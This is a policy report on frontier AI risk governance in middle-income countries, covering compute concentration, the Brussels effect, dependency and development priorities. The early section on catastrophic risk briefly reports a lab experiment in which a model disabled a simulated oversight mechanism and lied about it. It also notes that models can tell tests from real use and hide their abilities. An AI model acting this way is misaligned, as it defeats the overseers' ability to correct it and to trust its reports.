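# Middle-income countries and the governance of frontier AI risk

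## What frontier AI risk governance is, and where middle-income countries stand in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions, translate a contract or operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. Frontier AI risk governance consists of the laws, public institutions, company commitments and international arrangements that aim to stop frontier models from causing harm on a very large scale. Most of it is recent, and much of it comes from the places that develop the models. Middle-income countries are home to most of the world's people. They use these models and would share in any harm, but apart from China they train almost none of them.

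Because the frontier moves, lawmakers who want a fixed threshold have tended to base it on computing power. California did this in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to perform 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and state officials must reconsider the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

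Few organisations can pay for computing on this scale. The companies that train the leading models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 by those in China and 13 by those in the rest of the world. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so frontier development is probably even more concentrated. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to check those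 decisions.

### What counts as catastrophic

The word "catastrophic" covers a wide range of harms. SB 53 sets the threshold at a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. At the other extreme, some researchers are referring to human extinction. The broad sense of catastrophic risk includes all of these, as well as the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

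One risk is that someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause mass casualties. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The developers released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. It remains hard to judge how far material obstacles would still stop an amateur, so this is evidence only of a possible danger. It does show that the companies decide how to handle that danger, since they ran the tests, read the results and chose the safeguards.

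Loss of control means an AI system acting against human instructions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Most of the evidence for it comes from laboratories. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted it, made false statements about its actions.

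Experts disagree about how much such experiments show. Some think that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause extreme outcomes, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think such outcomes are plausible enough to prepare for. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause a real loss of control, partly because they lost track of long tasks. That judgement quickly became dated. By July 2026 the United Nations panel was citing a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel also found that current oversight does not reliably detect a model that hides its abilities. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker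 evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

Cyberattacks show most clearly why being far from AI developers does not protect a country. In the spring of 2026, frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within a few weeks. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to the United Nations panel, developers held the models back from general release and let a selected group of organisations use them for defence. A hospital or power company outside that group may well run the same software with the same flaws. The panel considers the global South disproportionately exposed because it relies on foreign software and has less capacity to absorb an attack. Safeguards also work less well in languages with little machine-readable text, in which models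 produce unsafe outputs more readily than in English.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

Legislators have two quite different ways of regulating AI risk, and much of the argument about middle-income countries turns on which one they pick.

A use-based rule regulates what someone does with an AI system. Legislators list sensitive settings, such as hiring, credit or health care, classify AI used in them as "high-risk AI", and place duties on whoever supplies or operates it. The classification does not depend on how capable the underlying model is, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a much more powerful model used to write poetry is not.

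A model-based rule applies to a model and the company that trained it, however customers use the model. Under SB 53, which is a rule of this type, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

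If a bank in Jakarta screens loan applications with a frontier model, a use-based law can require the bank to check for discrimination and let a human officer overrule the result. But the same model can also receive questions from someone trying to culture a pathogen, and that exchange involves no bank, hospital or employer for a use-based law to bind. The developer is best placed to test for this danger before release and train the model to refuse, and only a model-based rule requires it to do so.

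The European Union's AI Act, which legislators elsewhere often follow, contains both types. It has a list of high-risk uses and a separate set of duties for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". A country that copies only the list of high-risk uses therefore gets rules that largely leave out frontier risk. Bengio and colleagues note that the Act applies the term "systemic risk" to models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", while they use it for the effects of widespread AI deployment on society and the economy. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) found a similar division among American states, with some considering bills on frontier models and others concentrating on uses such as companion chatbots and automated decisions.

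A use-based law is no less serious than a model-based one, because it binds local banks, employers and hospitals, which a national regulator can visit and fine. In a country without frontier developers, a model-based law would apply only to foreign companies, and copying SB 53 word for word in Kenya or Malaysia would not by itself make any of them comply.

Model-based rules also become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then retrain the model for malicious purposes, and the United Nations panel rates the developer's remaining ability to prevent misuse as "almost none". But open-weight models appeal to states that fear dependence, because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign supplier can revoke access.

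### Which countries are middle-income

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, converted to US dollars using a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds for July 2026 to June 2027, which are applied to 2025 income. Lower-middle-income countries fall between $1,176 and $4,635, upper-middle-income countries between $4,636 and $14,375, and high-income countries above that. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are upper-middle-income and Kenya is lower-middle-income, according to *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the list kept by ACPE, an American accreditation body.

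These lines are only moderately informative. Six countries moved up a group in July 2026, none of them among those four, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) gives the reasons. Viet Nam and the Philippines reached the upper-middle group through growth. Jordan joined them largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census reduced its estimated population. The middle-income band is also wide, with an upper limit about twelve times its lower one. Income per person gives a rough idea of what a state can spend on testers, computing power and regulators, but it does not measure technical skill or diplomatic influence.

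"Middle-income" also differs in meaning from "middle power" and "global South", which are often used in its place. A middle power is a state that has influence in diplomacy without being a great power. "Global South" is a loose political term for the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America that share a history of colonial rule or late industrialisation. Canada, for example, is a middle power by most accounts, but it is a high-income country and is not considered part of the global South.

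China is a more awkward case because the World Bank counts it as upper-middle-income, yet it is a great power and the second-largest producer of advanced models. In practice, claims about what middle-income countries can or cannot do in frontier AI exclude China.

Three further terms describe how such states behave towards stronger ones. A rule-taker adopts or adjusts to rules written by others, with little say in them. A norm entrepreneur is a state, group or person that proposes a new standard of conduct and persuades others to accept it. One government can be either, depending on the issue, such as a rule-taker on chip exports and a norm entrepreneur on children's data. Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either, as when a ministry rents American cloud services and also runs Chinese open-weight models.

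Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by granting or withholding something it wants. Suppliers currently have most of the leverage in computing. The United Nations panel writes of "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and suggests that wider access to computing, regional development and better coverage of languages would weaken that power.

### The five tests

National AI documents differ so much in length, legal force and vocabulary that a general impression of them is not very useful. This report therefore applies the same five tests to each document.

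1. Does it name loss of control? Most AI policies call for human oversight, but they usually mean an official who reviews a loan or a diagnosis. That is a different matter from a system that resists correction, and only explicit wording shows that the drafters considered it.
2. Does it name mass-casualty misuse? Fraud and deepfakes appear in many AI policies. Help with biological weapons, or with attacks on a power grid, calls for other precautions and usually for other ministries.
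3. Does it place duties on model developers? This question separates model-based rules from use-based ones. It matters because the developer can look for a dangerous capability before anyone outside the company has access to the model.
4. Does it create a testing body? The usual form is an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and the United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A state with no testers of its own, or none it can borrow, has to take the developer's word.
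5. Does it require incident reports? Testing before release has become less dependable, because models now often distinguish a test from real use. Governments therefore need to learn what goes wrong afterwards. A state without a single frontier developer can still demand reports from its own hospitals, banks and network operators, which probably makes this the most affordable of the five.

California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, passes four of the five tests. It names loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, binds developers, and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It creates no public testing body; large developers need only describe how they use outside assessors. Since the law falls short of a full score even in the state where several of the leading companies have their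 headquarters, Kenya should not be expected to reach one.

The tests also measure only written attention to catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the quality of a country's AI policy and easier to produce than enforcement. A country with excellent protection against biased hiring software could fail all five, and a strategy could pass the first two with a sentence copied from a foreign document.

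Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya all have written AI policies to which the tests can apply. That sets them apart from most developing countries, fewer than a third of which have a national AI strategy, according to UN trade and development figures that the UN panel cites. The table lists the main policy or guideline in each country. Bills, decrees and successor plans have followed at different speeds.

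| Country | Population, 2025 (rounded) | Income group | Main AI policy document | Lead ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 36 million | Upper-middle | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | Ministry of Digital |
| Indonesia | 286 million | Upper-middle | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045 | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs |
| Brazil | 213 million | Upper-middle | Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan 2024–2028 | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation |
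| Kenya | 58 million | Lower-middle | National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy |

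## The view that these countries are rule-takers

People who call middle-income countries rule-takers argue that a country with little computing power, no frontier developer and a modest market will end up adjusting to decisions that companies and governments elsewhere make about the most capable models. Its government can write an AI policy without having much say over what goes into it. They accept that countries such as Indonesia and Brazil can regulate their own banks and hospitals.

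### Who has the computers, the models and the money

The most direct estimate of where AI computing power goes comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a data page by the research group Epoch AI. Its researchers used customs records and figures for China's own chip production to work out where chips ended up. They estimate that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The method works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The article also reports that the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China's share would be about 18% if measured by the number of chips, but many of its chips are slower.

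A data centre that Microsoft owns in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in the customs figures but as American when computing power is counted by owner. On that basis, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which may add a lot to that figure.

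Electricity data provide a rough check on the chip data. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up the power capacity of every AI data centre its researchers could identify. The United States had 67% of the total in 2024 and is projected to have 73% in 2030, when the ten largest national markets would have 93%. China's projected share for 2030 is only about 5%, so the study probably misses facilities there, but even a large correction would leave little for Brazil or Kenya.

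The United Nations panel's count of notable models was just as lopsided, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows how few places besides the United States and China produce them. Its list for 2025 has five models from South Korea and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. The list covers only selected places, but China is the only middle-income country in it. The Next Web (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state funding, so they exaggerate the gap between the two countries, but they still give an idea of what a newcomer would have to spend.

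Britain, Canada and France have one notable model each and also depend on American chips and cloud companies, so these figures alone do not show that middle-income countries are in a special position. Poorer countries have fewer ways to make up for these weaknesses, so the argument that they are rule-takers must also rest on claims about markets and expertise.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much control countries gain by building data centres at home. It uses public reports on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States to identify each operator's nationality. Nationality matters because a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

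American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. Kenya was one of five countries with both American and Chinese operators. Richardson and colleagues argue that where foreign firms run the most important facilities, following foreign rules may be "less a matter of choice than a result of structural reliance". Their data end in 2024, and they use investment as a stand-in for computing power. They found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Identifying those operators could only raise the American share, so 48% is a minimum for the sample, though not necessarily for the world.

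### Why the rules come from Brussels

The European Union has little of this computing power and few of the models, yet legislators elsewhere often start from its AI Act. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the mechanism in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), long before the Act existed. She argued that the EU can set rules for the world through its market alone, without treaties or threats.

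*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions on which the effect depends. The jurisdiction needs a consumer market so large that foreign companies cannot afford to leave it, regulators with the staff and powers to enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must also target something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as European consumers, rather than capital, which investors can shift out of a strict jurisdiction. The last condition is non-divisibility, which means that it is illegal, technically difficult or too expensive for a company to keep one version of its product for Europe and another for everyone else.

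When all five conditions hold, companies apply the European rule everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect. A customer in Nairobi then gets a product built to a European standard, even if Kenya has passed no such law. The de jure effect follows when foreign legislators adopt EU-style rules, sometimes because exporters that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs.

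This leaves other governments with little they can do. A country that dislikes a European rule gains nothing by passing a stricter one, and a laxer one makes no difference to companies that already follow the European standard. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls such governments "passive spectators". Bradford nevertheless rejects the charge of "regulatory imperialism", arguing that the EU wrote its rules mainly to build its internal market and that their influence abroad was largely a by-product.

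How well the Brussels effect applies to AI depends on the duty, and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) assesses different parts of the proposed Act separately. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells it in many countries. If European rules lead it to remove a dangerous capability before release, Kenyans benefit too. Appeals, notices and human review are much easier to vary by country, because a company can offer them in Germany but not in Brazil. Reporting can also vary, since informing officials in Brussels or California about an incident does not oblige a developer to inform Malaysia. Middle-income countries could therefore receive a safer model through the Brussels effect and still know very little about it.

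Recent evidence on the Act is mixed. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, draws on Thomson Reuters Foundation data covering almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But any company selling in Europe has to deal with the Act there, so a mention in a disclosure is not evidence that the company treats customers in Indonesia the same way. The article also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by making Europe-only versions of their products, which non-divisibility is supposed to prevent.

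The EU has also delayed its rules on high-risk AI. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, it moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the one for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. A country that copied only the high-risk chapter has therefore copied rules that the EU does not yet apply. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, have applied since August 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

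### Relying on someone else's tests

A government that wants to check a frontier model for itself needs access to the model, computers to run the tests on and people who know what to look for. Access has become harder to get. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, developers released 80 without the training code and offered 45 through an interface that lets outsiders send requests to the model on the company's own servers. A tester can learn a lot from the model's answers, but not how the company trained it or what the company left out of its safety report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they trained several of their largest models on, or for how long.

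Open-weight models solve the access problem, but testing them still requires hardware and staff. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that a government with large public computing facilities can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on imported hardware and foreign cloud companies faces tighter constraints. Indonesia is an example of policy advancing faster than capacity. In Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026), the telecommunications analyst Heru Sutadi approved of the country's direction on risk, ethics and human oversight, but said it still lacked computing infrastructure, talent and research, and had to become able to "develop, test, deploy and regulate AI independently".

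Until then, a ministry can rely on the developer's word or another government's. Suppose it is choosing between a Chinese and an American model. It could consult assessments by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, which Prabhakar and colleagues cite for their estimate that leading Chinese systems trail the best American ones by three to eight months. The centre may well be right, but it belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, and a ministry without testers has no good way to account for any resulting bias.

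### Dependency and digital colonialism

Bradford describes a fairly benign outcome, in which strict rules spread and consumers everywhere gain something. Other scholars describe the relationship much more harshly. Michael Kwet, writing about South Africa in 2019, used the term "digital colonialism" for American companies' control of software, hardware and networks in the global South, which lets them collect rent and data. The same year, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias used the term "data colonialism" to compare the capture of data about people's lives with the historical seizure of land and resources. Khodjaev, an essayist in Tashkent, calls AI sovereignty a "legal fiction" for most of the world and computing power "the cotton of the 21st century". The comparison is inexact, since Central Asia exported cotton and imports computing power, but in both cases outsiders control the industry that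 makes the commodity valuable.

These writers add that dependence benefits the foreign supplier. Data and fees leave the country, and the supplier sets the terms of the service it provides in return. Passing a good law does not end the dependence, because the supplier still owns what the law regulates and can withdraw it. In Bradford's theory, by contrast, a foreign company accepts a rule it would not have chosen in order to keep its access to a rich market.

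Bradford expects the strictest large regulator to prevail, while the dependency argument implies that rules will suit the supplier, which could mean weak rules or none. Most of the computing power is in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI statute. If middle-income countries copied European rules on hiring software but did not regulate frontier developers, the outcome could fit both arguments.

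Governments have tried to reduce their dependence on foreign AI by buying "sovereign" AI products. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell these with the promise of more local control over data and computing, but an issue brief from Stanford HAI finds that they often "reconfigure" dependence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the present effort with the earlier fight for sovereign oil. One discouraging difference is that a government cannot nationalise model weights on a server abroad, as oil states could nationalise deposits under their own soil.

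The colonial label has weaknesses of its own. Colonial powers ruled by force, while a government today can refuse a contract, though it loses something by doing so. The label also does not clearly distinguish Kenya from Canada, which rents much the same services. And it is little help in thinking about catastrophic risk, because a frontier model owned by Brazilians could be just as dangerous as one owned by Californians.

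### When copying is a choice

The main reply is that borrowing a rule can be a sensible decision. Bradford gives one reason, which is that European rules tend to be detailed and available in many languages, so a country with a small civil service can in effect "outsource" the drafting to a more experienced agency (Bradford's word, used without disapproval). Brazil's AI bill borrows from the EU's Act, but that alone does not make its senators rule-takers.

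Countries that adopt foreign rules also change them. Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2004 that Southeast Asian governments reshape foreign norms to fit their own practices and resist those that clash with them. In AI, the national approaches that Prabhakar and colleagues compare have not converged on one model. South Korea has a comprehensive statute, Japan has a law without penalties for private companies, and Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance. These differences offer only limited support for Acharya's argument, since India and China are the only middle-income countries in the comparison and Prabhakar and colleagues did not trace who borrowed what from whom.

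A more general objection is that independence is the wrong standard. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, finds choke points at every layer of AI, from minerals to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state maps its dependencies and spreads them among several suppliers. If almost no country can be independent at every layer, then lacking that independence does not make a country a rule-taker. A better test is whether its government could have decided otherwise.

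Similar wording doesn't show whether a country chose its rules, because a ministry with several options and a ministry with none might publish the same text. The drafting history is more useful. If officials compared the EU's approach with Japan's and gave reasons for their preference, or cut provisions that foreign suppliers wanted to keep, they were choosing. If the text was a condition of a loan or a trade agreement, or if exporters asked for it because they already complied, Bradford's account or the dependency account fits better. Enforcement is a separate matter, because a state can choose a rule freely and then lack the inspectors to apply it.

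The EU's delay is an unusually good test of this view. Any country that modelled its rules on the high-risk chapter must now decide whether to keep its own timetable. Legislators who postpone their law only because the EU did are acting as rule-takers, while going ahead would show that they have adopted the rules as their own. A postponement could also have local causes, such as missing technical standards, so the reasons legislators give in debate matter as much as the date.

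It is hardest to tell whether a country has made its own choice when it has no rule at all. One parliament might consider placing duties on frontier developers and decide that it could not enforce them against companies in California. Another might never discuss the idea because the foreign text it was working from covered only hiring, credit and health. Both countries would fail a test of whether they place duties on developers, but only the first would have made a decision about frontier risk.

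## The view that development and present harms should come first

Many governments that leave frontier risk out of their policies would say they did so deliberately. AI already harms their citizens through fraud, deepfakes and lost work, while most of its benefits go elsewhere. Officials who take this view can accept that a catastrophe is possible but object to making it the top priority. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). The grievances also include the treatment of workers who label training data and screen violent material, some of whom have gone to court in Kenya.

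### Risk in three intergovernmental texts

The Rio summit was a meeting of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In the summit's main declaration (BRICS, 2025), the leaders welcomed Indonesia as a member and Malaysia as a partner country, which is a looser tie. Kenya is neither a member nor a partner country.

The leaders also issued a separate BRICS statement on AI governance, limited to non-military uses. They promise to address "both immediate and long-term risks", but their examples of misuse are all immediate: fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. Other paragraphs deal with fake media, biased systems and job losses. Near the end they turn to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They worry that a few actors might own it, which would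 deepen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence". They do not consider that the owners might lose control of it. They ask for transparency about what goes into and comes out of AI models, which sounds like a duty on developers, but they do so in a paragraph on intellectual property.

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which covers Kenya, in July 2024. Its main list of risks includes electronic waste, biased data, job losses, election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The passage closest to catastrophic risk is a later one on safety, which warns of physical danger as generative AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. It credits a British government paper on frontier AI for these categories. The strategy also calls for the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in global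 debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but does not explain there what those risks are.

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is a resolution on helping poorer countries build and use AI. Member states call ending poverty "the greatest global challenge" for sustainable development. They mention AI's dangers only as "potential risks and challenges" from improper or malicious design and use. The resolution is non-binding and had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

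The African Union comes closest to passing the five tests, although everything it offers is a proposal.

| Test | BRICS | African Union | UN General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control | No, but promises human oversight | No, but lists "existential risks" as a topic for global debate | No |
| Names mass-casualty misuse | No | Partly, through risks to critical infrastructure | No |
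| Places duties on model developers | No | No, but proposes an ethics board to review large-scale AI projects | No |
| Creates a testing body | No | No, but proposes a centre to analyse safety and security risks | No |
| Requires incident reports | No | No, but proposes public registers that list incidents | No |

The ethics board, the most surprising of these ideas, would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant effect on African societies. Read literally, that includes developers in California, but the African Union has no way to make them apply.

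These omissions are only weak evidence of how middle-income countries rank risks. China, which has its own frontier developers, led the UN resolution and belongs to BRICS. It has since put development at the centre of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The United States also backed the UN resolution. Diplomats who need both powers to agree have good reason to keep the language on risk vague. Neither power is a member of the African Union, and the African text goes furthest on severe risk. However, it is also by far the longest of the three, so its drafters had more room to cover each topic.

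### Certain harms and few officials

The most practical argument for putting present harms first is that a small staff can do more about them. Suppose a ministry in Nairobi has ten people who understand AI. If they work on fraud, they can change the rules for Kenyan banks and phone companies and see within a year whether losses fall. If they work on loss of control of AI, the result depends mostly on what a few companies in California and China do. The officials could think catastrophe quite likely and still conclude that they would achieve more by working on fraud.

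The harms are easy to document. In a Kenyan survey by the polling company GeoPoll, 54% of respondents had experienced mobile money fraud, and 37% had lost money to a cyber incident in the previous 12 months. Of those who lost money, 74% lost less than 5,000 shillings (about $40). In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Observatório Lupa found that the spread of AI-made fake content rose by 308% in a year. That would be a quadrupling, although the headline of Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) implies a smaller increase. Only the Brazilian figure is specifically about AI. Mobile money fraud was common in Kenya before generative AI, and GeoPoll's figures do not separate out the cases in which criminals used it.

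Officials also have to weigh the benefits they might miss. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) points out that nearly 600 million Africans lack electricity, and a government facing that shortage has other work for its engineers besides evaluating foreign models. The African Union estimates that generative AI could add $110 billion to $220 billion a year to Africa's output if the continent captured 5% of the global gains. The 5% is an assumption, and the African Union acknowledges that evidence on AI's effects in Africa is lacking. Its figures are also inconsistent, since it equates a possible gain of $1.5 trillion with 6% of the continent's GDP but elsewhere puts that GDP at about $3.4 trillion.

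People who want more attention paid to catastrophic risks reply that a catastrophe would hurt poorer states more. The United Nations panel made this point about cyberattacks, and survey data on ordinary users are consistent with it. Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* covers seven countries, including Kenya, and finds that 33% of respondents use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and 30% use antivirus software. These figures describe people's phones and computers, and a power company may be better or worse protected than its customers. The argument about biological risks relies more on general reasoning. A country with few intensive-care beds and no vaccine factory would be poorly equipped for a pandemic, whether or not AI had helped to cause it.

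The reply is right about exposure, but greater exposure does not give the ten officials more influence over a developer. It is mainly a reason to do work that limits the damage, such as disease surveillance, backup power and faster software updates. Much of that work would be useful even if no AI catastrophe ever came, so a ministry that puts development first could agree to it without changing its priorities. The case for assigning scarce staff to frontier models themselves also depends on whether a middle-income state can affect how companies build or release them.

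### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Another objection is that safety rules favour whoever is already ahead. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and legal work for a new model cost $5 million, a company with revenue in the billions would hardly notice, while a start-up in Jakarta might have to close. Governments can also cite danger to justify withholding chips or model weights from countries that want to catch up. The BRICS leaders write that standard-setting must not create "barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies", and they encourage open-source development to help poorer countries build their own skills.

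The strength of this objection depends on how legislators write the rule. California's revenue threshold, for example, would spare the start-up in Jakarta. A rule without such a threshold, or one that required a licence for every large model, would be much easier to attack on these grounds.

Testing and incident reporting can also serve both agendas. A team that checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili can use many of the same methods to check whether it will write a convincing scam message. An office that receives reports of wrong diagnoses from hospitals could also receive a power company's report of an AI-assisted intrusion. The African Union's proposed registers would list the AI systems in use in member states, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. An office that ran such a register would have some of the contacts and habits needed to respond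 to a more serious incident.

The overlap has limits. Judging whether a model would help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and secure facilities, which a team that tests for bias or fraud does not need. Incident reports also work best for harms that start small and recur, as fraud does, but a catastrophe might come with no earlier incidents to report.

The two agendas may be easier to combine in politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) accepts that AI could lead to catastrophic damage, loss of control or human extinction, but recommends that campaigners for AI rules talk to the public about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. On this view, concern about present harms helps a government build support for rules that also cover severe ones. This works only if the rules do cover both, and a campaign about jobs could easily lead to a law that covers only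 hiring software.

The two aims conflict most directly over open-weight models. The BRICS leaders encourage open models, partly so that researchers and companies can inspect AI systems and contribute to them. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can then do little to prevent misuse. A government could partly resolve this conflict by supporting open release for most models and asking for tests before the most capable ones are released. The BRICS statement does not make this distinction.

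### Who should pay

The moral argument is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. A frontier developer keeps the profit from a new model, while people everywhere bear some of the risk, even if they never use it. Making the developer pay would be fair and would also give it a reason to be careful. Developing countries have long made a similar argument about climate change, asking the states that emitted the most to finance protection for the rest. For AI, this could mean that companies pay for independent tests of their models, or that rich states help fund cyber defences in hospitals abroad.

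None of the three texts makes this argument in full. The UN General Assembly resolution comes closest. It stresses the need for "adequate public and private financing" and encourages developed countries in particular to share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". But it sets no sum, and it asks for the money because developing countries are falling behind, not because anyone owes it for creating danger. Aid to close a gap can take the form of training courses and cloud credits, which may benefit the donor's own companies. Payment for risk would have to grow with the risk, and both China and the United States would owe it. Since China drafted the resolution and the United States supported it, it was never likely to include such payment.

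The usual argument for attending frontier safety meetings, even for governments that might see frontier safety as the rich countries' job, is that those who stay away leave the rules to others. This is hard to dispute, since governments have to be present to demand payment. The African Union agrees. It describes Africa's presence in global AI talks as limited and gives practical reasons such as meetings in expensive cities, late or missing information about events, and too few people who can follow the technical discussions. It adds that African experts are often central to these talks but attend after moving abroad. It proposes that African states agree on common positions beforehand and bid to host events.

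The staffing argument also applies here, because attendance still takes officials away from work on fraud and electricity. Common positions reduce this burden by letting one well-prepared delegate speak for many countries, but they do not guarantee that the companies or governments with frontier models will listen.

### What the public fears

Governments that put present harms first often imply that their citizens do too. Survey evidence only partly supports this, largely because few surveys include questions about severe risk.

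The most relevant recent poll, conducted in 2026 by the British firm Public First, questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil and Indonesia but not Malaysia or Kenya. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that slightly more than one person in three named the development of AI among their main worries for the next five years. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". However, eight of the 15 countries are rich, and the published summary does not break these fears down by country. Brazil was among the four countries most hopeful about AI's effect on society.

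An older Ipsos poll of 24,471 adults in 34 countries included a more direct question about a system out of control. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that an average of 27% thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world in 2023. The share was significantly higher in Indonesia. "Problems" could mean anything from a faulty chatbot to a disaster, so the answers are evidence of unease about control but not of how much harm people expected.

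Broader questions produce mixed results. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on nationally representative surveys, with face-to-face interviews in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. In Brazil, 48% were more concerned than excited about AI, close to the 50% in the United States, according to New Space Economy's summary (2026). Brazilians can evidently expect AI to help their society and still worry about it. The same is true of Indonesians. In YouGov's *AI’s rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 34% of them called themselves cautious, the highest share of any market surveyed, and at least a quarter called themselves optimistic. Malaysians are also among the more optimistic publics in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*.

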